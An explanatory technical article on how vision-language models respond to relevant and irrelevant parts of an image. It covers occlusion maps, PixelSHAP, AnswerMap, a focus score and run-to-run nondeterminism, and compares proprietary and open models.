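# Sensitivity and focus in proprietary and open vision-language models: responses to irrelevant parts of an image

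## How a vision-language model reads an image, and what sensitivity and focus mean

A vision-language model is a machine-learning system that takes an image and text and produces text. People use these models to read charts, transcribe documents, describe photographs and sort large collections of images. OpenAI's GPT-6, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini are proprietary models. Customers can use them only through a service, and the makers withhold the weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model turns input into output. Open models such as Alibaba's Qwen3-VL and Google's Gemma 4 have downloadable weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run them and inspect their internal workings.

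Most images contain details that are irrelevant to the question being asked. A scanned invoice may have a coffee stain, and a photograph of a street sign also shows the sky. If these details change a model's answers, anyone who asks the same question about thousands of images will get errors unrelated to what they want to measure. One view is that current proprietary models respond mainly to the relevant part of an image, while the responses of open models also shift when unrelated pixels change. Testing this view requires some knowledge of how a model turns pixels into an answer, and a few definitions.

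### From pixels to an answer

For example, a vision-language model might receive a 1920 × 1080 pixel bar chart of a company's yearly sales. Each bar is 60 pixels wide, a numbered axis runs up the left edge, and the company's logo, 120 pixels square, is in the top right corner. The question is "What were sales in 2021?" and the correct answer is 38 million.

Resizing usually comes first. LLaVA-1.5, an open model from 2023 that researchers still use as a baseline, pads every image to a square and shrinks it to 336 × 336 pixels, according to *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-language models* (2026). This leaves the 2021 bar about ten pixels wide. InternVL3.5, a newer open model, can instead split a large image into sub-images and encode each separately, so a boundary may cut through a bar. Proprietary services also resize images. Under the limits in Anthropic's *Vision* guide,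 Claude 4.7 and later models receive the chart at full size, while older Claude models receive it at 1456 × 819 pixels.

The model next cuts the image into small squares, or patches. In LLaVA-1.5 each patch covers about 80 × 80 pixels of the original chart, so a patch that contains part of the 2021 bar also contains white space and perhaps the edge of the next bar. An image encoder, a neural network trained on pictures, turns each patch into a vector (a list of numbers). Most encoders are vision transformers, in which the vector for one patch draws on the vectors of other patches through attention. Some designs restrict this mixing. *Counting Circuits* (2026) describes Qwen2.5-VL as using attention within windows. The encoder normally receives the image without the question, so it cannot use the question to favor the bar over the logo.

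A projection then converts the encoder's output into visual tokens, which are vectors the same size as those the language model uses for pieces of words. Many models also merge neighbouring patches at this point. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes a merger that compresses each 2 × 2 block of features into one visual token, and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports 3 × 3 blocks. Gemma 3 averages sixteen patches into each token, according to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026). After merging, the logo and the end of the chart's title can easily share a token.

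Designs vary considerably around this common path. Qwen3-VL also feeds features from three depths of the encoder into the first three layers of the language model. The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4 replaces the separate encoder with a single matrix multiplication applied to patches of 48 × 48 pixels (Gemma Team, 2026, *Gemma 4 Technical Report*).

The number of visual tokens for the same chart therefore varies widely between models. The counts below use the formula for Qwen3-VL in *VTCBench* (2025), OpenAI's published sizing rules for developers, and the default setting in Google's *Media resolution* guide.

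| Model | Access | Treatment of the 1920 × 1080 chart | Visual tokens | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | open | padded, shrunk to 336 × 336 | 576 | *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-language models* |
| Gemma 3 | open | scaled to 896 × 896 | 256 | *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* |
| Qwen3-VL | open | close to original size | about 2,025 | *VTCBench* |
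| GPT-4o | proprietary | shrunk to 1365 × 768, six tiles | 1,105 | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | proprietary | original size | 2,040 (before a billing multiplier) | OpenAI |
| Claude 4.7 and later | proprietary | original size | 2,691 | Anthropic |
| Gemini 3 and 4 | proprietary | set by a resolution option | about 1,120 | Google |

The language model processes the visual tokens together with the tokens of the question and produces its answer one token at a time. *LRCP* (2026), a paper on discarding surplus visual tokens, gives the usual expression for the probability of a whole answer. With V for the visual tokens, Q for the question and y₁ to y_L for the tokens of the answer, it is

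$$p(Y \mid V, Q) = \prod_{j=1}^{L} p(y_j \mid V, Q, y_1, \dots, y_{j-1}).$$

At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software either picks the most probable token or samples one according to those probabilities. V includes the logo's tokens in the same way as the bar's tokens. Any tendency to discount the logo is learned in training, and the model may have learned it well or badly.

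### Relevant region, sensitivity and focus

The relevant region is the part of the image that a correct answer depends on. For the sales question, it includes the 2021 bar, the year printed beneath it, and the numbers on the axis, which may be more than a thousand pixels away but are needed to read the bar's value in millions. If the chart used colours for different products, the relevant region would also include the legend. In a microscope photograph, the scale bar in the corner is relevant to a question about the size of a cell in the middle. The relevant region changes with the question. If the question were "Which company published this chart?", the logo would be relevant and the bars would not.

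If a study outlines the relevant region too tightly, it will count a proper response to a chart's axis as a fault. This is hard to avoid in practice because researchers working with thousands of images have to find the region automatically. Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, extracted the main noun phrase from each question, used an object detector to draw a box around the matching object, and refined the box to a pixel mask. On a benchmark with many charts and diagrams, Zhang considered the detector unreliable and blurred the whole image instead.

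Sensitivity is how much the model's output changes when a given part of the image changes. Zhang's version of it, the Visual Sensitivity Index, compares the model's probabilities for the next token on the original image x and on a copy x_σ with the relevant region blurred:

$$\mathrm{VSI} = \mathrm{KL}\big(f(\cdot \mid x, q)\,\|\,f(\cdot \mid x_\sigma, q)\big).$$

KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. A simpler measure is the flip rate, the share of cases in which the answer changes after an edit, but it misses changes in probability that leave the most probable answer the same. Suppose that swapping the logo lowers the probability of "38" from 0.95 to 0.60. The log-probability, the logarithm of that probability, falls from about −0.05 to −0.51, but "38" is still the most probable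 answer, so this case does not count as a flip.

A model should be highly sensitive to changes inside the relevant region but not to changes outside it. Its answer should change if someone redraws the 2021 bar to reach 25, but not if they replace the logo. Focus is how concentrated the model's sensitivity is in the relevant region. Measuring it requires edits of comparable size and strength inside and outside that region. In a test of Qwen3-VL-8B on 200 samples, Zhang found a median index of 0.09 when the blur covered only the relevant region and 2.78 when it covered the whole image. This gap is not evidence of poor focus, because the second blur also covers the relevant region, along with any useful context that the detector's box left out.

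Resizing can spoil the comparison less visibly, by reducing detail in parts of the image that the researcher didn't edit. Suppose a researcher adds a blank strip, 300 pixels high, beneath the chart as a distractor, meaning added content that leaves the correct answer unchanged. Older Claude models have a limit of 1,568 visual tokens per image. Under the rule in Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes* guide, the original image shrinks to 1456 × 819 pixels, and the taller one shrinks to 1288 × 926. Every bar is therefore about 12 per cent smaller in width and height than in the resized original, and a changed answer might have nothing to do with distraction. Anthropic offers a setting that rejects oversized images with an error, which at least alerts the researcher to the resizing problem.

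### Four patterns of response

Three versions of the sales chart are enough to show the patterns: the original again, one with a different logo, and one with a redrawn bar. A focused model answers 38 to the first two, with almost no change in log-probability, and gives the new value for the third.

A model with diffuse sensitivity also responds to the logo, the background colour and the font of the title. The response is repeatable, so the model answers 41 every time the researcher submits the chart with the new logo. There is good evidence that unrelated visual content can affect the computation. *The Alignment Illusion in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports a test in which 13 models received the visual tokens of an image from a different question. Their accuracy was lower than with no image, by a median of 5.0 percentage points. When noise replaced the image, the median difference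 was 2.1 points. A whole unrelated image is a much larger change than a corner logo, so the experiment does not estimate the effect of a logo.

Models can also be insensitive to relevant content, in which case the answer stays at 38 after the bar has changed. Zhang tested six open models released between 2023 and 2025 on three benchmarks of visual perception. Depending on the model and benchmark, blurring the relevant region left the next-token probabilities nearly unchanged (an index below 0.05) on 40 to 97 per cent of samples. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, Zhang and Wang, 2026) progressively blurred images from twelve benchmarks and found that substantial fractions of three models' answers stayed the same at every level of blur and still received credit.

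Some of this insensitivity is harmless. A blurred dog is often still recognisable, and a model that then keeps its answer has done nothing wrong. On a benchmark about whether objects are present, Qwen3-VL's error rate was 10.5 per cent among the fifth of samples on which it responded least and zero among the fifth on which it responded most, which suggests that ignoring the region leads to some errors on that benchmark. On another benchmark, built around fine visual distinctions, the pattern was reversed, with 15 per cent errors in the least responsive fifth and 25 per cent in the most responsive. The threshold of 0.05 is also a choice, since Zhang found no natural break between responsive and unresponsive samples. An unchanged answer is easier to judge when a bar in the sales chart is redrawn, because redrawing changes the correct answer and blurring may not.

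The remaining pattern is instability on identical input. The researcher submits the same chart and question five times and gets 38, 38, 41, 38 and 41. If the researcher submitted each version of the chart only once, this variation would look just like diffuse sensitivity, because a different answer would seem to result from the change to the logo. The researcher can tell the two apart only by submitting the unedited chart repeatedly.

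These patterns describe how a model responds to a particular image and question, and one model can show several of them across a dataset. For each model, Zhang ranked the samples by how strongly the model responded to the blur, then compared the rankings between models. The average rank correlation was a moderate 0.40, and it remained positive between models from different developers. The images and questions therefore account for part of what looks like a trait of a model. A comparison of proprietary with open models has to use the same images and questions for both groups, or it will partly measure the difference between the datasets.

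### What researchers can observe in each kind of model

With an open model, a researcher can inspect every step of how the model processes the chart. The attention weights show how much the answer's position draws on each visual token. The gradient gives the rate at which the log-probability of "38" changes with each pixel, for all pixels at once. Researchers can also replace internal states, as when they inserted another image's visual tokens in the 13-model experiment.

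These readings need interpretation. Zhang points out that an attention map alone does not establish that the model used the information it attended to. On 83 samples that drew almost no response from Qwen3-VL, a simple classifier trained on each model's encoder output told blurred images from clean ones with 72 to 79 per cent accuracy, while the model's top answer token changed on only 2 to 11 per cent of the samples. The blur had registered in the encoder but had little effect further on, which a study of outputs alone could not have shown. However, the classifier tested only whether the blur could be detected, not whether the evidence for the answer had been lost.

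A researcher studying a proprietary model has the submitted image and the returned text, sometimes with log-probabilities, which have become harder to obtain. Google introduced log-probabilities for Gemini on its Vertex AI platform in July 2025 (Dong, 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*). Later, J_Kvt reported on Google's developer forum that Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash returned none (*Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*), and a reply in the thread confirmed that this was intended for all 3.x models. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* guide tells developers to remove log-probability and temperature settings (temperature controls the randomness of the output) from any request with reasoning switched on. Developers can switch reasoning off in GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. Anthropic's compatibility layer, which lets developers call Claude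 with OpenAI's software, ignores requests for log-probabilities and for a fixed random seed, according to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* page.

A reasoning model may also generate intermediate text before it answers, from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models* guide, developers can get a summary of that text but not the original. If the logo misled the model during this stage, the summary might not show it. The makers publish their rules for image dimensions, as the examples above show, but much of what happens to the image afterwards is unknown. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026), a survey of recent designs, limited its comparison to open-source models and to technical reports with verified architecture and parameter counts.

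These differences in access can bias a comparison. Suppose a study reports log-probability shifts for Qwen3-VL and flip rates for GPT-6 Astra. The open model will tend to look more sensitive to the logo because log-probabilities reveal shifts too small to change the answer. The proprietary model will look focused partly because the study can't detect such shifts in it. A fairer test would use flip rates for both models and submit every image several times. It would also match the use of reasoning as far as possible, such as by switching on the thinking mode in Gemma 4 or choosing a GPT-6 model that can run without reasoning. Even then, a difference in flip rates would not show whether the cause was training, model size, or the bar occupying more visual tokens in one model than in the other.

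## Maps made by hiding parts of the image

A researcher without access to a model's internal workings can find out which parts of an image affect its answer by hiding one part at a time and repeating the question. Scores for how much hiding each part affects the answer, laid out over the image, form an occlusion map. Because the map covers the whole image, it can reveal sensitivity in places the researcher would not have thought to check.

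### How an occlusion map works

For the sales chart, the researcher first submits the original image with the question "What were sales in 2021?" and records the probability that the model gives to its answer, "38". They then paint a black square over the top left corner, ask again, and record the new probability of "38". They move the square a short distance and repeat the process until it has covered every part of the chart. With a for the original answer, I for the image, q for the question and Ĩ for the image with the square at position (i, j), the score for that position is

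$$S(i,j) = \log p(a \mid I, q) - \log p(a \mid \tilde{I}_{(i,j)}, q).$$

Suppose the model gives "38" a probability of 0.95 on the original chart. If a square over the top of the 2021 bar lowers this to 0.20, the score there is 1.56. A square over the logo that lowers it to 0.94 scores 0.01. If hiding the neighbouring bar raises the probability to 0.98, the score is −0.03, which means the bar was making the model slightly less likely to give its answer. When the model is confident, scores can't fall far below zero, because a probability can't exceed 1. At 0.95 the lowest possible score is −0.05, while positive scores have no upper limit.

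The researcher has to choose the size of the square and the distance between positions. A large square hides the bar together with its neighbours, and a small one may leave enough of the bar visible to read. Smaller steps require more masked copies, each of which needs a separate call to the model. With a 56-pixel square that moves 28 pixels at a time, the 1920 × 1080 chart needs about 2,480 copies.

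A related method, RISE, hides many places at once. As *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) describes it, RISE draws random masks on a coarse grid, enlarges them to the size of the image, and records the model's confidence under each one. The map is the average of all the masks, weighted by confidence, so a place scores highly if the model tended to be confident when that place was visible. *AnswerMap* (2026), which proposes a more efficient method, reports that RISE needs 4,000 to 8,000 calls per map.

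Both methods need the probability of the answer. If a proprietary service doesn't provide it, a researcher can map only which parts of the image change the answer when hidden. Maps built from gradients or attention weights, as in *Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?* (2025), require access to the model's internals, so they work only for open models.

### Occlusion maps of chemistry questions

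In *Evaluating Large Language Models on Multimodal Chemistry Olympiad Exams* (December 2025), Cui, Yao and colleagues tested 40 proprietary and open models on 473 multiple-choice questions from US competitions. Each question came with an image, such as a molecular structure, a graph or a drawing of apparatus. They also made occlusion maps, using the 56-pixel black square and 28-pixel step described above, and measured the probability of the option the model had chosen.

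The maps compare prompting for a direct answer with prompting for step-by-step reasoning, not proprietary with open models. The paper does not state which model was used for the maps or how many questions were mapped. Its confidence comparison includes only questions answered correctly under both prompts. The one question whose maps it prints is excluded from that comparison because direct prompting gave the wrong option.

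That question concerned stereochemistry, the arrangement of a molecule's atoms in space. Under direct prompting, the influential squares clustered around a single methyl group. With step-by-step reasoning, the model chose the right option, and the influential squares covered several of the groups attached to the central atom. Cui and colleagues also compared the largest absolute score in each map and found that it tended to be higher under direct prompting. They interpret the broader pattern as a sign that the model was comparing evidence across the image. This is plausible when the relevant region is itself spread out, so a broad map is not necessarily a fault.

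However, the maps are weak evidence about focus. The printed versions show only the 15 most influential squares, which would hide a faint response spread over the rest of the image. The largest score in a map doesn't show whether the peak lies in the relevant region. The formula contains the image and the question but no reasoning text, so it is unclear whether the model wrote new reasoning for each masked copy. If the original reasoning stayed in the prompt, the model could have copied its conclusion from there, which would have reduced the effect of every mask for a reason unrelated to comparing evidence.

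### Redundancy, interactions and artefacts

Suppose the sales chart also has the number 38 printed above the 2021 bar. If the square hides only one of them, the model can still read the value from the other. Both places therefore score close to zero, although the model depends entirely on the two together. This kind of redundancy is probably common. *Intriguing Properties of Large Language and Vision Models* (2024) reports that models of that period still performed relatively well with some of an image's patches blacked out.

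The opposite problem arises when the model needs two parts of the image together. If the chart has no printed number, the model needs both the bar and the axis to read the value 38. Hiding either one removes all support for the answer, so each gets the full score and the map counts the same evidence twice. The table gives the scores for an idealised model whose answer is either fully supported (1) or not supported at all (0). Its last column uses Shapley values, a way of dividing credit that comes from game theory and is used in the next method.

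| What the answer needs | Score from hiding one item | Score from showing one item alone | Shapley value of each item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either the bar or the printed number | 0 each | 1 each | ½ each |
| Both the bar and the axis | 1 each | 0 each | ½ each |

No column is sufficient by itself. Shapley values avoid the zeros, but they give the same result for two opposite situations.

The mask can also create evidence. For example, a black square placed on top of a dark bar may make the bar look taller, so the answer changes because of what the researcher drew. Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, showed that results can also depend heavily on the fill. They studied a detector of AI-generated photographs, not a vision-language model, and tested maps by removing the regions the maps highlighted. In one version of the detector, replacing those regions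 with the average colour instead of a blur reversed the sign of the measured advantage for a whole family of maps.

### PixelSHAP: hiding whole objects

*Attention, Please! PixelSHAP Reveals What Vision-Language Models Actually Focus On* (Goldshmidt, 2025) introduced a method that hides objects instead of squares and needs only the model's text output. A detector finds the objects in the image, and a segmentation model outlines them. The researcher then hides different combinations of objects and asks the same question about each edited image. A separate program turns each response into a vector, and the cosine similarity v between the new and original vectors measures how close the two responses are.

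The Shapley value of object i averages the change in v when that object becomes visible, over all combinations S′ of the other objects:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S' \subseteq S \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S'|!\,(|S|-|S'|-1)!}{|S|!}\,\big[v(S' \cup \{i\}) - v(S')\big].$$

The factorials give equal weight to every order in which the objects could appear. Ten objects have 1,024 combinations, so Goldshmidt hides each object on its own and then adds a sample of combinations. Goldshmidt justifies this with earlier work on text prompts, where scores from single removals had a 92 per cent correlation with exact Shapley values. The shortcut is least reliable when objects are redundant, because removing only one of them gives a score of zero.

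Because PixelSHAP works from text, it can be used with any proprietary model, but its scores are harder to interpret. "Sales were 38 million" and "Sales were 41 million" may have very similar vectors even though the answers differ, while a harmless change of wording lowers the similarity. PixelSHAP also gives no score to anything the detector doesn't recognise as an object, so it would not reveal that a model responds to the texture of a wall or the colour of the sky.

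Goldshmidt applied PixelSHAP to two proprietary and two open models on the same photographs. GPT-4o, one of the four, wrote a question about each photograph and named the object needed to answer it. The masks used to hide an object were a box around it, a mask following its outline, and a box that left neighbouring objects visible. The table shows how often the object with the highest PixelSHAP score was the one GPT-4o had named.

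| Model or simple rule | Access | Box sparing neighbours | Outline | Plain box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | proprietary | 60.6% | 57.6% | 53.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | proprietary | 67.5% | 59.6% | 58.1% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | open | 49.8% | 49.3% | 43.9% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | open | 52.7% | 49.8% | 50.8% |
| Choose the most central object | – | 37.5% | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| Choose the largest object | – | 22.7% | 22.7% | 22.7% |

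Both proprietary models did better than both open ones under every mask, and Goldshmidt concludes that more advanced models attend more precisely to what matters. This is some of the most direct evidence that proprietary models are more focused, but it has several weaknesses. The gap depends on the mask. GPT-4o led Llama by 8 points with the neighbour-sparing box but by only 2 with the plain box. The paper does not give the number of photographs. LLaVA-1.5-7B dates from 2023 and both open models are small, so capability may explain much of the difference. The measure also records only which object came first, so a model that depended heavily on the right object and slightly on everything else would score the same as one that depended on the right object alone.

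### AnswerMap: asking about strips

*AnswerMap* reduces the number of calls by cutting the image into K rows and K columns. The model receives each strip by itself, with a yes-or-no question about whether the thing the researcher is looking for appears in it. The probability of "yes" for row i, multiplied by the probability for column j, gives the score of the cell where they cross:

$$M_{ij} = p_i^{\text{row}}\, p_j^{\text{col}}.$$

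If a row gets 0.9 and a column 0.8, their shared cell gets 0.72. An 8 × 8 map takes 16 calls, compared with 65 for an occlusion map on the same grid (64 masked images and the original).

One test of AnswerMap deleted the eight highest-scoring cells, an eighth of the image, and repeated the question. With Qwen3-VL-4B, on 400 questions about text in photographs, this changed 53 per cent of the answers that had been correct. Deleting the top cells of an occlusion map changed 49 per cent, and deleting random cells changed 8 per cent. On three other open models, AnswerMap's lead over occlusion was less than one percentage point, so its main advantage in this test is that it needs less computation. AnswerMap also ran on GPT-6 Sol, which can return the necessary log-probabilities, but the paper shows those maps without measuring their accuracy.

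Multiplying rows by columns can create false matches. If a photograph contains two matching trucks, one at the top left and one at the bottom right, the map also lights up the empty cells at the top right and bottom left. Evidence that spans several strips also causes problems. The column containing the 2021 bar leaves out the numbers on the axis, so the model may recognise the bar but be unable to read its value. Thin strips remove even more context, and in the paper's tests the maps became much worse when the grid had 40 rows and columns. The method is also a poor fit for models that force images into a square. LLaVA-1.5 would shrink a 1920 × 135 strip of the chart to about 24 pixels in height.

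A more basic problem with using AnswerMap to measure focus is that the model answers a different question. A model may correctly say that the strip with the logo doesn't contain the 2021 bar, and still change its sales figure when someone replaces the logo. The map shows where the model recognises something, but not which parts of the image change its answer, so a tidy AnswerMap is not evidence that a model is focused.

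### A focus score

An occlusion map becomes easier to compare across models when a single number summarises it. One such number is the share of the total absolute score that lies inside the relevant region, divided by that region's share of the image area. With R for the relevant cells and N for the number of cells in the grid,

$$F = \frac{\sum_{c \in R} |S_c| \,\big/\, \sum_{c} |S_c|}{|R| / N}.$$

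Absolute values prevent positive and negative scores from cancelling out. A score of 1 means the relevant region has no more than its proportional share of the sensitivity.

For example, a 10 × 10 grid might have 10 relevant cells. Model A has an absolute score of 0.90 in each relevant cell and 0.01 in each of the other 90. Its relevant cells add up to 9.0 and the whole map to 9.9, so the relevant share is 0.91. Dividing that share by the fraction of the grid that is relevant (0.10) gives a focus score of 9.1. Model B has a score of 0.10 in every cell, so its relevant cells add up to 1.0 out of 10.0. That is a share of 0.10 and a focus score of 1.0. The two models have almost the same total sensitivity (9.9 and 10.0), but nearly all of Model A's is in the relevant cells.

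The highest possible score is 1 divided by the region's share of the area, or 10 in this example. A region that fills half the image can't score above 2. If the relevant regions vary widely in size, an average over images will therefore depend mostly on the images with small regions, so a comparison between models needs to use the same regions and grid.

The focus score also doesn't measure how strongly a model responds to the image. If every value in Model A's map were a hundred times smaller, the score would still be 9.1, although the model would hardly respond to the image. Reporting the map's total alongside the score would show this difference. Redundant information in the image, such as the number printed above the bar, can lower the score of a model that uses the right evidence. Run-to-run variation pulls the score towards 1, because random differences have positive absolute values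 in every cell.

### Why a map must beat a blob in the centre

Photographers tend to put the subject in the middle. *Look Where You Say You're Looking* (2026) compared models' attention with boxes that people drew around the parts of images they considered important for answering questions. Those parts tended to lie near the centre, so a map that highlights the middle of every image will overlap with many of them, even though it contains no information about any model.

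The focus score can have the same problem. Suppose the 10 relevant cells form a block in the middle of the grid, and someone draws a blob that spreads its weight equally over those cells and 10 others around them. Half of the blob's weight is in the relevant region, which gives a focus score of 5. A score of 4 on such images may make a model look well focused even though its map has a smaller share of its weight in the relevant region than a blob drawn without consulting the model.

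An overlap score alone can favour a map that has nothing to do with the detector. Kuturin and colleagues compared 15 methods with three controls: random noise, a blob in the centre, and a map of the edges in the image. On 200 photographs with a locally edited area, the centre blob scored 0.462 for overlap with that area, compared with 0.256 for the occlusion map and 0.170 for the random map. In a causal test, however, removing the region highlighted by the occlusion map changed the detector's output clearly more than removing a random region did, while the centre blob showed no such advantage.

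They also report the share of each map's positive score that fell inside the edited area, which is close to the numerator of the focus formula. It was 0.287 for occlusion, 0.252 for the edge map, 0.216 for the centre blob and 0.168 for random noise. Random noise falls evenly over an image, so 0.168 is roughly the edited area's share of the image. Dividing by it gives focus scores of about 1.7 for occlusion, 1.5 for edges and 1.3 for the blob. On this evidence, a focus score of 1.5 would not be impressive. But the detector looks for traces of generation that may be spread across a photograph, so a vision-language model asked about one object could have much higher focus scores.

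Similar controls are useful for judging the other maps. In the PixelSHAP comparison, choosing the most central object was right 37 per cent of the time, which makes LLaVA-1.5's 50 per cent less impressive. *AnswerMap* used its maps to estimate the position of a described object on two benchmarks. The estimates from Qwen3-VL-4B's maps fell inside the correct box 71 and 68 per cent of the time, compared with 58 and 41 per cent for a guess at the exact centre of the image. The model's attention at its best layer did no better than the centre guess on either benchmark.

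A map is also informative only if the model responds to the image. An earlier version of Kuturin and colleagues' detector called 96 of 100 edited photographs real, and none of its maps did better than random noise. Small models may have a similar problem on hard questions. When Cui and colleagues removed the images from the easier half of their chemistry set, the accuracy of the open Qwen2.5-VL-3B rose by 2.4 percentage points, while that of the proprietary o4-mini fell by 35.8. An occlusion map of the smaller model on those questions might show plenty of sensitivity, but little of it would help the model find the answer.

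### Object importance in people and models

Another way to judge a map is to compare models with people. Wen, Madinei and Eckstein (2026), in *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Perception*, used an image-editing model to remove one object at a time from 307 photographs of complex scenes, producing 1,306 edited versions. They asked 227 people and 19 models to describe in one sentence what was happening and to leave out objects that did not help explain the scene. No person saw two versions of the same photograph.

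The importance of an object was the average difference in meaning between descriptions of the original and descriptions of the version without it. Each model described every image five times. With E for the program that turns a description into a vector, d for descriptions of the original and d′ for descriptions of the edited version,

$$\mathrm{CSS}(o) = 1 - \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\cos\big(E(d_j), E(d'_k)\big), \qquad N = 5.$$

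Filling the gap with realistic background avoids the black squares and silhouettes that other methods leave, but an editing model can also alter pixels elsewhere in the image. Kuturin and colleagues found that one tool made a median of 34.5 per cent of its changes outside the area it was supposed to edit, while two other tools made about 1 per cent or less there. Wen and colleagues used a different tool and had people check each removal, but only for whether the object was gone. Any stray changes were at least the same for people and models.

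The most important object for a model was also the most important for people in 57 to 65 per cent of scenes. This was below the 73 per cent agreement between two groups of people, but well above the 25 per cent or so expected from random choice among the three to six removable objects in each scene.

Compared with people, the models gave more weight to objects that were large, close to the centre or visually conspicuous, and less weight to human figures. Removing a fishing rod from one scene made people see the objects around it as a pile of rubbish rather than fishing equipment. The models gave more importance to a large white bird. They could often guess from the surroundings that the scene involved fishing, and some described the rod as if it were still there. Wen and colleagues identify the preference for large objects as the main reason for the gap between models and people. The models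 with the strongest preference tended to match people least often, and the correlation across the 19 models had a magnitude of 0.61 (p = 0.02). But this was one of four explanations they tested, and the result would not remain significant at the 5 per cent level after a standard correction for four tests.

These preferences complicate the use of a centre blob as a control. If a model gives too much weight to the middle of an image, an accurate map will look rather like the blob. The best images for telling a model's map from the blob have small relevant regions near the edge, such as a chart's legend or a microscope's scale bar. A focused model will score high on these images, while the blob will score close to zero.

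Seven of the 19 models were open, so this is also the largest comparison of object-level maps across proprietary and open models on the same images, with 307 scenes. All 19 results fell within a range of eight points, and chance alone gives each a margin of about five or six points either way, so a large difference between the two groups on this task is unlikely. However, the comparison measured agreement with people about a whole scene, which may not reflect focus on the region that a specific question depends on. The models were asked to describe the photographs, so no part of them was strictly irrelevant.

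Other studies that compare proprietary and open models do not provide full maps for both. *Peek-a-Boo Reasoning* (Chaturvedi, Nair and colleagues, 2025) reports results for two proprietary and two open models on 1,611 images, but its tests hid only annotated regions and randomly chosen ones. *ViRA* (2026) compares seven models on 14 sets of images but prints heatmaps only for the five open ones, because the heatmaps come from attention weights, which are unavailable for the proprietary models. Occlusion would work for both kinds of model. Mapping 300 images on an 8 × 8 grid would take 19,500 calls per model, not counting repeated submissions.

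## Separating a response to the image from random variation

Run-to-run variation can look like diffuse sensitivity, so both occlusion maps and flip rates must be corrected for it. The size of the correction depends on the model and the task.

### Why identical submissions differ

One source of variation is deliberate: the software may sample each token instead of picking the most probable one. The probabilities come from scores z, called logits, that the model computes for the tokens. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, give the usual formula for the probability of token i at temperature T:

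$$P(i,T) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

Suppose that at a temperature of 1, a model shown the sales chart answers "38" with a probability of 0.8 and "41" with a probability of 0.2. If the same chart is submitted twice, the two answers will differ 32 per cent of the time. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "38" rises to 0.94 and the answers differ 11 per cent of the time. At zero, the model always takes the most probable token, so the two answers should always match.

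In practice, a model often gives different responses to the same input even at temperature zero. Computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A service processes requests from many customers in batches, and batch size can change the order of the additions. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) reports a test in which the open model Qwen3-235B was asked about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 had the same first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens and eight as New York City. Replacing the relevant operations with versions unaffected by batch size made all 1,000 texts identical.

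Hardware can add to the random variation, because a service may send consecutive requests to different processors. Chauvin and colleagues sent GPT-4.1 the single letter "x" repeatedly over two weeks and found that the log-probabilities fluctuated around their averages. Such small shifts rarely change an answer with a probability of 0.95, but they can reverse the order of two answers with probabilities of 0.501 and 0.499.

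Hidden reasoning gives small differences more chances to grow. If each token had a 1 in 10,000 chance of coming out differently, a one-token answer would almost always recur, but two reasoning texts of 10,000 tokens would match only 37 per cent of the time. Different reasoning may still lead to the same answer. The reasoning setting also affects what a test can detect. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, trained an open text model on medical advice, some of it harmful. With reasoning off, the model's answers shifted steadily as the harmful share rose, but with reasoning on they did not shift until 90 per cent of the training advice was harmful. A baseline measured with reasoning off is therefore of little use for judging edits tested with reasoning on.

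The model may also change during a study. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) distinguishes version drift, where the provider keeps the model but changes its infrastructure, filters or default settings, from product drift, where the provider replaces or removes the model behind a name. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 model services every hour for more than four months and flagged 37 suspected changes. Of these, 34 affected open models hosted by outside companies, and none affected the 19 services run by OpenAI. Researchers can therefore be sure that an open model stays fixed only if they keep their own copy. A researcher who submits all the original charts in June and the edited ones in July can't separate the effect of the edit from that of an update, so alternating between them is safer.

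### How much answers vary

In *M3-Test*, Wan and Wang (2026) tested four open models on 1,500 questions about photographs, always taking the most probable token. They blurred images, misspelled questions and combined such changes, but some planned changes had no effect on the input, for instance when a short question received no misspelling. This produced 37,842 groups of identical submissions for each model, averaging about eight submissions per group.

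| Model | Groups with more than one answer | Groups with more than one grade |
|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 1.7% | 0.4% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 7.9% | 1.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 1.7% | 0.6% |

Most of the differences were in wording and did not affect whether the answer passed. Counting every change in the text as a flip would give a much higher baseline for Qwen2.5-VL than comparing grades.

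Wan and Wang also reran every case in which a Qwen model had failed on a combined change to image and question. About 90 per cent of the failures recurred and 10 per cent did not. Among matched cases that had passed the first time, only 0.3 per cent (Qwen2.5-VL) and 0.6 per cent (Qwen3-VL) failed on the rerun. Results probably changed more often among the failures because of selection. Cases chosen because they failed once include many in which the model was nearly tied between answers, and some of these change on a second attempt. Collecting striking examples of a logo changing an answer involves the same kind of selection, so researchers need to rerun such examples before interpreting them.

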